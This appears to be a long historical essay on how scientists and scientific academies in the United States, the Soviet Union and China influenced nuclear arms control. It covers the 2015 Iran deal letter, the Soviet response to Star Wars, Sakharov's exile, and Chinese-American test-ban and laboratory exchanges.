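The Iran nuclear deal was more closely contested. Iran and six world powers concluded it on 14 July 2015, and Congress then had about two months to review it. On 8 August, 29 American scientists, including six Nobel laureates, wrote to President Obama to praise the deal. According to The Iran Primer's *US Scientists Endorse Deal in Obama Letter*, they said it had "much more stringent constraints than any previously negotiated non-proliferation framework". Three of them were from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University (CISAC, 2015). Nine days later, more than 70 specialists issued a statement supporting the deal (Arms Control Association, *70-Plus Nuclear Nonproliferation Experts Announce Support for Iran Nuclear Deal*, 2015).

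The Times of Israel's *Top US scientists pen letter in support of Iran deal* (2015) described the letter as an attempt to help the White House win over at least a third of either chamber of Congress. The deal was not a treaty, so it did not need Senate approval. Congress could pass a resolution rejecting it, but Obama could veto the resolution, and 34 senators could uphold his veto. In the end, 42 senators supported him, one more than he needed to stop the resolution from reaching a final vote.

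If the scientists won over two of those senators, they spared Obama from having to use his veto. To save the deal, they would have had to win over at least nine, which seems unlikely because the vote mostly followed party lines. The letter therefore *lent legitimacy* to the deal. If senators' papers showed that the letter had decided enough votes, the verdict would rise to *changed the timing or feasibility*.

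Scientists' support can matter because an agreement that fails in a legislature may never take effect. It is most likely to help when the vote is close, some legislators are undecided, and their doubts really are technical. Endorsers also need to be at least as credible on the subject as the experts on the other side. The laureates of 1999 had almost none of these advantages.

### Signs of borrowed authority

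Some warning signs are visible long before any archive opens. Scientists may endorse something false if their hosts choose the evidence and they cannot gather their own. They may also be right and still change nothing, if the government has already decided. The 1952 commission had both problems. The scientists who wrote to Obama could read the whole agreement and judge it for themselves, but the negotiators had already finished.

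An investigation can be credible even when its hosts control access. The Soviet Academy decided when American seismologists could travel to Semipalatinsk in 1986, but the seismologists brought their own instruments. Meselson's team needed an invitation to Sverdlovsk, but once there it could compare an official list with gravestones and interviews. A useful test is whether the scientists could have discovered something their hosts wanted to hide. They can improve their chances by choosing some of the sites and witnesses themselves, and by publishing any requests their hosts refuse.

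A large number of witnesses is a poor substitute for this. Needham did not believe that hundreds of people could have joined a patriotic conspiracy, but the commission heard them under its hosts' supervision. Wu's memoir mentions a Chinese lieutenant who did not want to lie to the commission about where he had found some fleas, because Chairman Mao had taught him not to lie. Wu's colleagues had to persuade the lieutenant that the struggle against the enemy came first. The commission might have learned more from a private conversation with him than from the other 600 interviews.

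## Does a tie to the state help or hinder a scientific society?

The Chinese Academy of Sciences could not question the germ-warfare charge of 1952 because of its tie to the state. But such a tie can give scientists influence that outsiders lack. In the 1980s, for example, Evgeny Velikhov could argue with Mikhail Gorbachev in person.

### The paradox of state strength

In a 1995 article, *The paradox of state strength*, Evangelista argued that private contacts across borders had influenced Soviet arms policy more than international relations theorists of the 1970s would have expected. Those theorists thought such contacts had little effect on military policy, especially in a secretive dictatorship. By their reasoning, Soviet arms policy was one of the least likely places to find foreign influence, as he noted in *Transnational relations, domestic structures, and security policy in the USSR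 and Russia* (2009), a chapter first printed in 1995.

To change a policy, scientists have to reach someone with power and then get their proposal past anyone else who could stop it. In a centralised state, few outsiders reach the top leaders, but a leader they persuade can order the change. In an open state, scientists can easily meet a senator or testify to a committee, but so can their opponents, and any of several agencies or legislators may be able to block the proposal.

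Evangelista tested this by comparing Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence in the 1980s with policy after 1989, when Gorbachev's reforms had loosened the Communist Party's control. Soviet scientists were now freer to promote their ideas but less successful in getting the government to adopt them. Others had gained the same freedom. Military officers in the new parliament defended nuclear testing, and Soviet and American supporters of missile defence had a better chance of forming alliances. Orders from the top had also lost much of their force. Eduard Shevardnadze, Gorbachev's former foreign minister, wrote that a directive works only on people tied to the centre by common interests or by obedience and fear.

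The comparison is useful because the country and many of the people stayed the same. But the economy was also collapsing after 1989, and Gorbachev was losing power, so the scientists might have lost influence even without the political reforms. Arms control continued despite their decline, and Soviet nuclear testing stopped in 1990.

Centralisation is also not enough by itself, because scientists need a leader who wants to hear from them. Leonid Brezhnev's Soviet Union was at least as centralised as Gorbachev's, but in 1967 Mikhail Millionshchikov would not even pass American questions about missile defence to his superiors. Evangelista recognised this, and for his book he also compared periods when leaders were open to new policies with periods when they were not.

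### A cheap answer to Star Wars

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles useless. His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon known as Star Wars, included research on lasers and other beam weapons in orbit. Two months later, at a conference sponsored by the Soviet Academy, scientists founded the Committee of Soviet Scientists for the Defence of Peace Against the Nuclear Threat. Velikhov chaired it. His deputies were Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Academy's Space Research Institute; Sergei Kapitsa, a physicist with a popular television programme; and Andrei Kokoshin, a military analyst.

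Sagdeev and Kokoshin led a study of SDI, and the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S.–Soviet Forum on Nuclear Winter* (1984) printed a summary. In one of the study's calculations, 1,000 missiles with ten warheads each face three layers of defence, and each layer stops 90 per cent of the missiles that reach it. The first layer lets 100 missiles through, the second ten and the third one, so ten warheads still land. The study put the cost of one layer at about $400 billion and estimated that countermeasures would cost only 1 or 2 per cent as much as the defence system.

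Engineers could counter SDI by adding decoys, spinning the missiles so that a laser could not keep heating the same spot, or fitting engines that burned out sooner and gave the defence less time to fire. The Committee advised the government to rely on such measures, which it called an "asymmetric response", instead of building a Soviet version of SDI.

The government did not follow this advice at first. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry in the party's Central Committee. On 15 July 1985 the leadership approved two huge research programmes, one mainly for ground-based defences and the other for space weapons. The programmes were meant to have the technology for a layered defence ready by 1995, in case the country decided to build one.

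The leadership had heard the sceptics' case. Velikhov had also chaired a commission for the defence industry's supervisors, which concluded that prototype beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. But the internal reports recommended more research, which may have helped the industry argue for its programmes. The industry had a detailed proposal ready, and the leaders who worried about missile defence had no practical alternative. Less than two months after the decision, *Time* published an interview in which Gorbachev called missile defence "sheer fantasy", so he had apparently accepted the scientists' argument but not yet acted on it.

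Soviet policy changed after the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, where Gorbachev and Reagan failed to agree on deep cuts because of SDI. Two days later the Politburo asked the military and the defence industry to speed up work on countermeasures. The resulting plans relied mostly on proven technology and were relatively cheap. According to Podvig, they gave Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue arms reductions.

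Meanwhile, the Soviet programme to match SDI was losing political support. In early 1987 officials cancelled the weapons experiments on Skif-DM, a prototype for a laser battle station, because they could have embarrassed Soviet negotiators. The spacecraft failed to reach orbit that May, and by September all work on its successor had stopped. In December Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated 2,611 missiles but did not limit SDI.

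### How much did the Committee's advice matter?

The Soviet Union adopted roughly the policy the Committee had recommended, but the military and the defence industry had their own reasons to choose it. Some of the countermeasure projects dated from 1984 or earlier, and the army and the missile designers wanted to modernise their missiles anyway. Gorbachev was extremely worried about the burden of military spending. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that a panel of Soviet scientists told a Moscow news conference in December 1986 that they could defeat SDI for "a fraction" of its cost. The Politburo had already ordered work on countermeasures by then, so the panel was publicising that decision as much as it was influencing policy.

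The Committee also gave the military a reason to worry. Westwick (2008) argues in *The strategic offense initiative?* that historians have overlooked a Soviet fear that orbiting lasers could attack targets on the ground. In its published report of 1984, the Committee devoted a chapter to this danger and warned that beam weapons would be especially effective in a surprise attack. A general could accept everything the scientists wrote about decoys and still conclude from that chapter that the Soviet Union had to stop SDI. The Soviet government kept linking cuts in long-range missiles to limits on SDI until 1989.

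The Committee probably *changed the timing or feasibility* of the INF Treaty, since it gave Gorbachev an early reason to think he could safely reduce his missiles even if SDI continued. Its contribution was modest, because cost, the military's own plans and the wish for an agreement also favored this course. If the minutes of Soviet leaders' meetings showed that Gorbachev's doubts about SDI came from the military's studies, the verdict would drop to *no visible effect*.

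Velikhov's position was more clearly useful when he wanted to show foreigners secret sites. In 1987 he invited Thomas Cochran, the American physicist who had organised the seismic monitoring in Kazakhstan, to bring congressmen and journalists to a radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 missile defence treaty. The next year the Soviet government offered to dismantle the radar. In 1989 he got Cochran into a laser centre at Sary Shagan that the Pentagon had portrayed as a missile defence site. The visitors found ruby lasers with a total output of about 100 watts and a 20-kilowatt carbon dioxide laser, when the United States was already testing a megawatt laser. Von Hippel recalled in Physics Today that an American weapons expert who saw the pictures called the lasers toys.

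### The price of affiliation

In return for such access, Soviet scientists gave up control over whom they sent abroad and what their delegates could say. In December 1980 the Soviet Academy wanted to hold preliminary arms control talks with its American counterpart. Five secretaries of the Central Committee voted on the request, according to the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science (16 Dec 1980, St 241/9)* (2016). They approved the talks but told the Academy to clear its list of delegates and their instructions with the party's science department and the foreign ministry, then submit both for confirmation. Soviet delegates might speak frankly in private, but the party had read their formal position in advance. China's government also controlled its delegation to Pugwash.

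American hosts often did not get the Soviet scientists they had asked for. Philip Handler, a biochemist who was president of the US National Academy of Sciences, complained in *Statement by Philip Handler* (1980) that distinguished Soviet scientists would accept an invitation to speak and then fail to appear, or that "some unworthy substitute" would come instead. He added that the Soviet side almost never agreed when Americans suggested particular guests for the exchange programme.

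Soviet scientists also could not discuss their own country's weapons. The Committee's study of SDI used basic physics and Western publications such as *Aviation Week*, and no Soviet military research. Von Hippel, then chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, noticed that joint discussions therefore concentrated on American weapons. This tended to support the Soviet claim that the Soviet Union was only responding to the United States. He still thought the Committee should not be dismissed as a propaganda vehicle, because its leaders were serious about arms control.

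Sometimes they misled people anyway. In December 1985 Velikhov and Sagdeev spoke to reporters alongside a deputy chief of the General Staff. Asked whether the Soviets would try to match SDI, Velikhov replied, "We are not getting involved in any adventures" of that kind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to ‘Star Wars’*. Five months earlier, the leadership had approved a secret programme to match SDI. Velikhov may not have known all the details, or he may have thought that research did not count, but in either case foreign journalists could not rely on his answer.

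Such influence also depends heavily on one or two patrons. Sagdeev reported informally to Shevardnadze, who in 1989 dropped the Soviet demand that SDI be limited before long-range missiles were cut. Westwick notes that Shevardnadze did this without the approval of the five agency heads who normally settled Soviet positions on arms control. A scientist with such a patron could bypass the defence bureaucracy. But Shevardnadze resigned in December 1990 and Gorbachev lost power a year later, and the scientists had no comparable influence over their successors.

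### Sakharov and the suspended exchanges

The bomb designer Andrei Sakharov was both a member of the Academy and the country's best-known dissident. After he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan, the Politburo decided to banish him from Moscow and strip him of his state awards. The Bukovsky Archive's *8 January 1980 (Pb 177/X) Sakharov* (2017) includes the draft decrees. On 22 January, police stopped the Academy car he was travelling in and KGB officers got in, according to *The Exile of Sakharov* (1980) in the underground human rights journal *Khronika tekushchikh sobytii*. The authorities sent him to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners.

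The Soviet Academy could not protect Sakharov, but it did not expel him. The Federation of American Scientists (1980) had feared that it would expel him at a meeting on 4 March, and tried to prevent this by publishing a poll of 1,280 members of the US academy about a pledge in his defence. The poll may have helped, though Soviet academicians also had their own reasons not to set a precedent for expulsion.

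Handler called Sakharov's exile "an act of deliberate bad will", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US scientist says exile will hurt US-Soviet flow*. The US academy's council then voted 10 to 3 to suspend joint symposia and workshops with the Soviet Academy for six months. The first meeting suspended was an Arizona conference on lasers for 20 Americans and 15 Soviet scientists, according to Nature's *Hamburg forum a success* (1980). The council let scientists decide according to their own consciences whether to continue individual visits. Handler said that ending these visits would have hurt Soviet colleagues more than the officials responsible. When Sakharov's situation had not improved after six months, the council extended the suspension indefinitely.

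The US academy made this decision itself, but its government was moving in the same direction. The State Department had already deferred high-level exchanges because of Afghanistan, as Physics Today reported in March 1980. *The Helsinki Forum and East-West Scientific Exchange* (1980), the CSCE's record of a hearing on 31 January, includes remarks by Representative George Brown introducing a bill to limit scientific exchanges over Sakharov's treatment. Handler insisted that the academy had its own reasons. It had not cut exchanges over Afghanistan, which he considered a matter for governments, and he had warned the Soviet Academy about its treatment of scientists as early as 1973. His argument is fairly convincing, but defying Washington would have been better proof of the academy's independence.

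The suspension did not free Sakharov, who stayed in Gorky for almost seven years. It also did not cover arms control. In June 1980, with the symposia still suspended, the US academy proposed talks on international security in Moscow. It had just created the 16-member Committee on International Security and Arms Control for this purpose. The Soviet Central Committee secretaries approved the preliminary talks 13 days after Handler told a conference in Madrid that the symposia remained suspended. The dialogue began in 1981, and Velikhov led the Soviet side. An independent society could publicly protest a government's conduct and still talk to that government's scientists about nuclear weapons.

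Sakharov could say in public what members of the Committee could not, but he probably told Gorbachev little that was new. Gorbachev allowed him back to Moscow in December 1986, and at a forum there in February 1987 Sakharov argued, with Gorbachev listening, that the Soviet Union should stop making arms cuts depend on SDI. Within weeks Gorbachev separated SDI from the talks on intermediate-range missiles, and some accounts credit Sakharov with the INF Treaty. Westwick calls the story of his decisive influence "mythology". Sakharov had been out of weapons work since 1968, and Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, gave Gorbachev similar advice that February.

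### The limits of independence

American scientists faced restrictions too. Evangelista and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the State Department barred members of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's advisory board from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. They had much more freedom than Soviet delegates, since they could resign from the board and say what they liked, but resigning would cut them off from the official connections that made them interesting to the Soviet side. Some American delegates kept in close touch with the White House partly because this raised their standing with foreign colleagues.

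Pugwash also faced political pressure. A Senate subcommittee on internal security published a staff study of it in 1961, when critics were accusing the conferences of serving Soviet policy. A government can influence a delegation without having to approve it if scientists fear that joining would damage their reputations.

An independent society may also support its government's position. In March 1986 physicists from the US academy's arms control committee briefed the State Department on whether SDI weapons could attack the ground. They judged such attacks technically possible but much less effective than nuclear weapons, and saw no reason to negotiate separate limits. At Reykjavik, Reagan assured Gorbachev that SDI was not meant for attacking the ground and that no weapon was more effective than a ballistic missile. The physicists were probably right about the technology, but their advice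 reinforced what the administration already believed and did little to calm Soviet generals who judged a weapon by what it could do.

### Going through Congress

American scientists who opposed SDI had little hope of persuading Reagan, so they tried to persuade Congress and the public instead. The Federation of American Scientists, which had about 5,000 members, was set up to lobby. In December 1983 Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield held a forum on nuclear winter, the severe cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. Velikhov and Kapitsa testified alongside American scientists and appeared on national television, and Velikhov endorsed a nuclear freeze. Meanwhile, the freeze campaign was winning support through local and state referenda.

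Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long criticised missile defence, attacked the technical claims for SDI at home and explained its weaknesses to Soviet scientists. Congress became more sceptical, kept SDI to research and development, and rejected the administration's attempt to reinterpret the 1972 treaty. Von Hippel thinks this made SDI look less threatening, making it easier for Gorbachev to stop insisting on limits. Congress also had budgetary reasons for restraint, but if von Hippel is right, American scientists may have influenced Soviet policy as much through Congress as through their friends in Moscow.

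This route was slow, as in the long campaign against testing, and opponents of arms control could use it too. But the decentralised system made scientists hard to stop completely. Evangelista points out that senior officials disliked the monitoring project in Kazakhstan but had little control over how lower-level officials handled its export licences and visas. Once Congress wrote a limit on testing into law, a new administration could not simply ignore it, whereas Gorbachev's moratorium had no such protection.

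The two kinds of society achieved most when they worked together. Cochran needed Velikhov to enter Sary Shagan, and few Americans would have believed Velikhov's description of the lasers without Cochran. Working together also helped reformers inside the Soviet Union. Before von Hippel addressed an audience that included Gorbachev in February 1987, Kokoshin made sure the speech would recommend reorganising armies so that they could defend territory but not easily invade. Von Hippel knew that Soviet reformers were using him to give their own proposals foreign support. He suspected that the Federation's name helped, because it sounded as if he spoke for all American scientists.

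| | State-affiliated society | Independent society |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Excellent if a leader is willing to listen, otherwise poor | Easy to obtain, but rivals have it too |
| Freedom | Officials approve delegates and instructions, and criticism of the state's own weapons is risky | Members choose their own positions, but those who advise the government may face restrictions |
| Credibility abroad | Foreigners value the link to the leadership but suspect propaganda | Usually higher, though foreigners may mistake a private opinion for an official one |
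| Durability | Influence may end when the patron leaves | Success comes slowly, but a law can outlast the government that opposed it |

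## What have Chinese scientists done in nuclear arms control?

In 1955 Bertrand Russell wrote to Li Siguang, a prominent Chinese geologist, about the manifesto that led to the Pugwash conferences. Foreign ministry officials met many times to discuss how China should respond and drafted replies in Li's name, and the matter reached the office of the prime minister, Zhou Enlai. Li took no part in the discussions, and Russell never received an answer. The historian Gordon Barrett recounts this in his 2022 book *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy*.

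Officials also kept close control of the Chinese scientists who did join Pugwash. Barrett's *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences* (2018), which draws on newly available Chinese archives, describes how senior Communist Party officials helped choose the delegates, shaped what they said and set their aims between 1957 and 1964. The delegates were supposed to win over sympathetic foreign scientists and show that China and the Soviet Union stood together. In 1960 officials may also have wanted them to open a private channel to the incoming Kennedy administration.

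The main delegate was Zhou Peiyuan, a theoretical physicist with a doctorate from the California Institute of Technology. According to *Minding the Gap*, a later chapter by Barrett, Zhou had official approval to attend four conferences between 1957 and 1960. The last was in Moscow, where he met Jerome Wiesner, who was about to become Kennedy's science adviser. If Chinese officials did want a private channel to Kennedy, Wiesner was a good person to approach.

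For the next twenty-five years, official Chinese attitudes to Pugwash ranged from ambivalence to hostility, and China returned only in the mid-1980s. China's quarrel with Moscow probably explains much of this. By 1960 the Soviet Union had stopped helping China build a bomb, so Chinese delegates had little reason left to show solidarity with it. Pugwash also favoured a test ban, which China opposed because it had not yet tested a weapon. Some friendships survived, and Wiesner renewed his acquaintance with Zhou when he visited China in 1974.

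### The bomb-maker's objection

In 1963 Zhou Enlai asked Zhu Guangya to report on the new Limited Test Ban Treaty. Zhu was the chief organiser of China's bomb project and had a doctorate in nuclear physics from the University of Michigan. He called his report "The Ban on Nuclear Tests Is a Big Scam". According to *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang, 2019), a history of the talks between American and Chinese scientists, Zhu argued that the United States and the Soviet Union had already done nearly all the tests they needed and that the treaty let them do the rest underground, while China still had to make its first tests in the atmosphere. He concluded that the treaty's main purpose was to stop the Chinese bomb, and he advised the government to learn to test underground quickly. The government put him in charge of that work.

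Zhu was partly right about Kennedy's motives, but China ignored the treaty and exploded its first bomb in October 1964.

In 1986 China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, gave in to international pressure and decided to stop testing in the atmosphere, overruling the managers of the weapons programme. Zhu and his colleagues learned that foreign politics could suddenly restrict their work. They also expected the United States to push for a complete test ban soon, because American weapons designers had little left to improve. The Chinese scientists persuaded their government to speed up its underground tests while it still could. They now had a practical reason to talk to American scientists, who might know what restrictions were coming.

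### A frightening list

Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford particle physicist, wanted to begin arms control talks with Chinese scientists. He chaired the US National Academy of Sciences' arms control committee, which had been meeting Soviet scientists since 1981. He also advised the Chinese government on a particle collider in Beijing, so Chinese scientists already knew and respected him. The Chinese Academy of Sciences at first replied that it was a civilian body and not the right partner for such talks. But its president, who had worked on the bomb, agreed to gather a group to meet Panofsky on 23 May 1988.

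The guest list included the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb, a chief architect of its nuclear tests and several other weapons scientists. Panofsky called it "somewhat frightening". About thirty people came, and Panofsky had only an American undergraduate with him to take notes.

The Chinese participants wanted to know how an unofficial committee worked and who paid for it. Panofsky said private foundations did, and that the committee kept the US government fully informed. When someone asked whether its advice influenced government decisions, he answered that "we can't be certain". One Chinese speaker pointed out that if his side accepted government money, its members would not be speaking as independent scientists. Panofsky replied that he knew the two sides were not alike, but that informal talks would still be useful. He openly criticised American nuclear doctrine at the meeting,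 but no Chinese participant directly questioned any part of China's.

Zhu stayed away, although Panofsky thought the decision about further talks was Zhu's. Tsung-Dao Lee, a Nobel laureate at Columbia University, arranged a lunch for the two men the next day. China's Nationalist government had sent Lee and Zhu to the United States together in 1946 to learn how to make atomic bombs. At lunch Zhu mentioned the "political sensitivity" of setting up a Chinese committee and then said, "I will do my best."

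He got permission from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. On 7 and 8 October 1988, six Chinese specialists met a delegation from Panofsky's committee in Beijing. Zhu again did not attend, but Hu Side, a weapons designer who led much of the Chinese side's work, later recalled reporting to him every night. Zhu would then suggest questions to ask and opinions to express. At the closing banquet, Panofsky tried to tell Zhu how the talks had gone and was puzzled that he was uninterested in the details.

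The Americans also had official contacts, but these were looser, and nobody in Washington sent them opinions to express each evening. The State Department briefed them before they left, and the American ambassador encouraged them and warned that the Chinese might fill the time with prepared speeches.

### What they talked about

Hu explained why China saw little value in a treaty that banned only large underground tests. A hydrogen bomb has two stages, and the first, a fission bomb called the primary, sets off the second. Hu said the primary was the main problem for designers and usually yielded less than 10 kilotons, so they could keep testing it under a 10-kiloton limit. Even a 1-kiloton limit would allow useful experiments. He wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to cut their tests to between one and three a year.

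This was a sound technical argument, but it also suited China, which tested much less often than the superpowers. In May a Chinese participant had said that China would prefer a yearly quota to a complete ban, because it needed tests to check that its weapons were reliable.

China's official position was that it would join arms control talks only after the superpowers had made deep cuts and stopped testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Several Chinese participants told the Americans privately that this position had softened significantly, though Chinese diplomats were not saying so in public.

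The talks stopped after the Chinese government crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989, and resumed in California in October 1991. By then Zhu chaired a permanent body, the Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control. His employer, the defence science commission COSTIND, sponsored the group at first, and a nominally non-governmental peace association later took over. All the group's members worked for the government, so it was a state-affiliated society.

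In California, Zhu said that people had exaggerated the military significance of nuclear weapons. He also called on every nuclear power to promise not to use them first. Wang sees this as a sign that a bomb-maker had become an advocate of arms control. He may be right, but China had long promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and Zhu could have said the same thing even if the Americans had never come to Beijing.

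### Did the talks lead China to sign the test ban?

China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on the day it opened for signature, 24 September 1996. Richard Garwin, who had served on the American committee from the start, later listed China's signature among the important achievements of the talks. American members had argued that peaceful nuclear explosions, for uses such as digging canals, were not worthwhile. Panofsky made the narrower claim that this argument had probably helped persuade China to stop defending such explosions and join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992.

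The dates are evidence against Panofsky's account. According to a report by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, China was still asking for an exception for peaceful explosions during the test ban negotiations, which began in 1994. It dropped the demand before signing, but that may not have been because of the American scientists. He Zuoxiu, a Chinese physicist who had defended the explosions against Panofsky, told Wang that he changed his mind because he realised how much they would pollute, not because of anything Panofsky had said.

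Garwin's claim is harder to check because the Chinese archives are mostly closed, and Wang concludes only that the effect of the talks is difficult to measure. But there is better evidence for other explanations of China's signature.

China had almost finished the tests it wanted. When the United States moved towards a test ban in 1992, Zhu and others persuaded their government to begin a second accelerated series. In March 1994 Du Xiangwan, a senior weapons scientist and a member of the Chinese group, told a visiting American that China would certainly sign the treaty, but only after a few more tests. China carried out its last test on 29 July 1996 and announced a moratorium within hours. These tests helped its designers make smaller and safer warheads. China conducted 45 or 46 tests in all, compared with 1,054 by the United States.

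Foreign pressure was also growing. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (2000), write that Japan suspended grants to China after a test in May 1995 and froze them that August for the rest of the year. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie near the Chinese test site, formally protested. After France finished testing in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Most developing countries wanted a ban, and China had been calling for nuclear disarmament for decades. Gill and Medeiros conclude that China signed the test ban treaty largely for its image, despite "deep reservations" among its military scientists.

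The army opposed the treaty almost until the end. The Carnegie Endowment's *Chinese Reactions to the Indian and Pakistani Tests*, which draws on interviews in Beijing, reports that in 1996 the army produced technical evidence that the treaty would harm China's security. COSTIND, which had sponsored the talks with Panofsky, then persuaded the foreign ministry to accommodate some of the army's concerns. The top leaders made the final decision.

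Zou Yunhua, Zhu's assistant on arms control, took part in the talks of 1988 and later worked with Panofsky at Stanford. She was well placed to know whether the American scientists had influenced China's decision, and had every reason to mention it if they had. But the summary of her study, CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, gives other reasons for China's signature. China had always said it wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, it needed peace to develop its economy, and it already had an effective nuclear force for self-defence. The account is sympathetic, written by an official, and leaves out Japan's aid and the army's objections, but it still fits the other evidence better than Garwin's claim does.

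Zou also writes that China wanted safeguards against the abuse of on-site inspections and insisted that the treaty not take effect until every country able to test had joined, including India, Israel and Pakistan. The final text included a similar condition.

The talks probably did more to build Chinese expertise. In September 1990 Zhu held a meeting at COSTIND to expand its arms control staff, and he helped make arms control physics a subject students could train in. This was useful to the foreign ministry, which had little technical knowledge of its own. Several of the people who had met Panofsky became China's leading specialists. However, China would need such experts as soon as it entered serious negotiations, and Zhu had begun preparing for a test ban two years before he met Panofsky.

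### Inside the weapons laboratories

Weapons scientists from the two countries were also visiting each other's laboratories. Siegfried Hecker, the visitor Du spoke to in 1994, directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997. He describes the visits in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026).

Chinese scientists' involvement in nuclear arms control began in 1978, when Los Alamos showed a Chinese delegation some of its unclassified research. The delegation included Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai who had close ties to the weapons programme. Yang later arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, to see the Chinese test site at Lop Nur. Agnew walked through the tunnels and took home some rock samples for his old colleagues to analyse. The Chinese asked him for help with electronic locks that prevent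 anyone from setting off a weapon without authority. The US Department of Energy refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it.

Both sides were collecting intelligence. Three of the five Americans who visited Lop Nur in 1990 worked on foreign intelligence. Hecker thinks Chinese visitors cared less about particular secrets than about how American laboratories trained people and organised research.

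In October 1994 Hecker took four colleagues to the Chinese weapons laboratory at Mianyang, which Hu Side now directed. Hu and his staff wanted to work with the visitors on basic science, and some also hoped to discuss warhead safety. They did not mention that the laboratory was carrying out a nuclear test that week.

The two governments approved a much narrower programme than the scientists wanted. American officials limited it mainly to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and keeping nuclear material secure, and a committee from several agencies supervised every contact. The most important result came in June 1998, when scientists from both countries demonstrated a complete system for guarding and tracking nuclear material at a civilian institute in Beijing.

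The programme ended the following year. In 1995 someone had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, an American submarine missile warhead. A House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen the designs of America's most advanced warheads. After the *New York Times* reported this in March 1999, the government dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos. Prosecutors never charged him with spying. He spent months in solitary confinement and pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologized to him.

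Hecker thinks the Cox report did great harm and that nobody has proved the claims of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. He directed the laboratory for most of the period in question, so he is hardly neutral. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified information by spying and that this had probably sped up its weapons development. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also advised the government not to give up its scientific contacts, and Congress ignored this advice.

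China cut off contact with the American weapons laboratories. When Hecker tried to revive the programme in 2004, Hu supported him, but General Qian Shaojun, who ran Chinese weapons research, wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". The head of the American weapons agency could get his colleagues to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial", and the programme never resumed. According to Hu, the accusations had humiliated Chinese weapons scientists too, because much of the Chinese public believed them.

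The unofficial talks continued because Hu's laboratory was meeting academics from Stanford and the US academy's committee, neither of which was part of the Department of Energy. Hecker, who moved to Stanford in 2005, recalls that his Chinese colleagues at first saw nuclear terrorism as a problem for other countries. He credits several visits and workshops with changing their minds before the 2008 Beijing Olympics. The two governments then worked together to protect radioactive material near the venues. Hecker was describing his own success, and Beijing, as the host city, had its own reasons to worry about terrorism, but his claim of persuasion is more specific than any made for the test ban.

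### Bad news travels upwards

In November 2023 Chinese and American officials met in Washington to discuss nuclear arms control. The following March, experts from both countries held unofficial (Track II) talks in Shanghai. China sent 17 people under Hu Side, who was still advising its leaders on nuclear weapons. In July 2024 China suspended the official talks.

The foreign ministry blamed the suspension of talks on American arms sales to Taiwan. *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why* (Kulacki, 2024) argues that the Shanghai meeting probably contributed. One Chinese expert who had attended such meetings for years told Kulacki's organisation, the Union of Concerned Scientists, that he had "lost heart" and that the chance to avoid an arms race had gone. Other participants were less gloomy but not encouraging. Kulacki reports that someone summarised their views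 for senior officials, and thinks the summary very likely influenced the decision.

Another participant, Liu Chong of a government research institute in Beijing, described a similar mood. He said the two sides' earlier points of agreement were weakening and that they disagreed more about basic facts, according to Sinification's *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*.

The experts' pessimism probably reached the leadership, but it is much less certain that it made a difference. China had wanted the United States to give up its policy of "strategic competition", and the official meeting in November had already shown that it would not. That and the arms sales gave Chinese leaders enough reason to stop talking, whatever their scientists told them. At most, the experts removed an argument for continuing. The unofficial talks may still have helped to end the official ones, although people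 usually hope that such talks will keep a channel open when official ones fail.

Some unofficial meetings continue. *Root Causes of Instability in the Sino-American Relationship* (Ford, 2025) contains the remarks Ford prepared for one at Harvard in November 2025. But Hecker wrote in July 2026 that such dialogue was limited and technical cooperation on nuclear matters was essentially nonexistent.

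### Evangelista's questions

At a conference in 2023, Evangelista asked whether Chinese scientists had privileged access to their leaders, as some Soviet scientists had. He also asked whether Chinese leaders could carry out the scientists' recommendations if other parts of the security establishment objected.

A few weapons scientists have had such access. Zhu wrote for Zhou Enlai in 1963 and took his request to the Central Military Commission in 1988, and Hu was still an adviser in his old age. But they ran the weapons programme, and their best-documented successes with the leadership, in 1986 and 1992, were requests to test faster. Evgeny Velikhov gave Gorbachev reasons not to build weapons, but there is no good evidence that a Chinese scientist has persuaded a leader to do without a weapon or a test that the army wanted.

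Chinese leaders can overrule the army and the weapons programme, as Deng did in 1986 and his successors did when they signed the test ban in 1996. Evangelista thought this power could make scientists influential in a centralised state. In both cases, however, the leaders were responding to foreign pressure, and in 1986 they were overruling the scientists. In 1996 they also gave the army much of what it wanted by letting it finish its tests before they signed.

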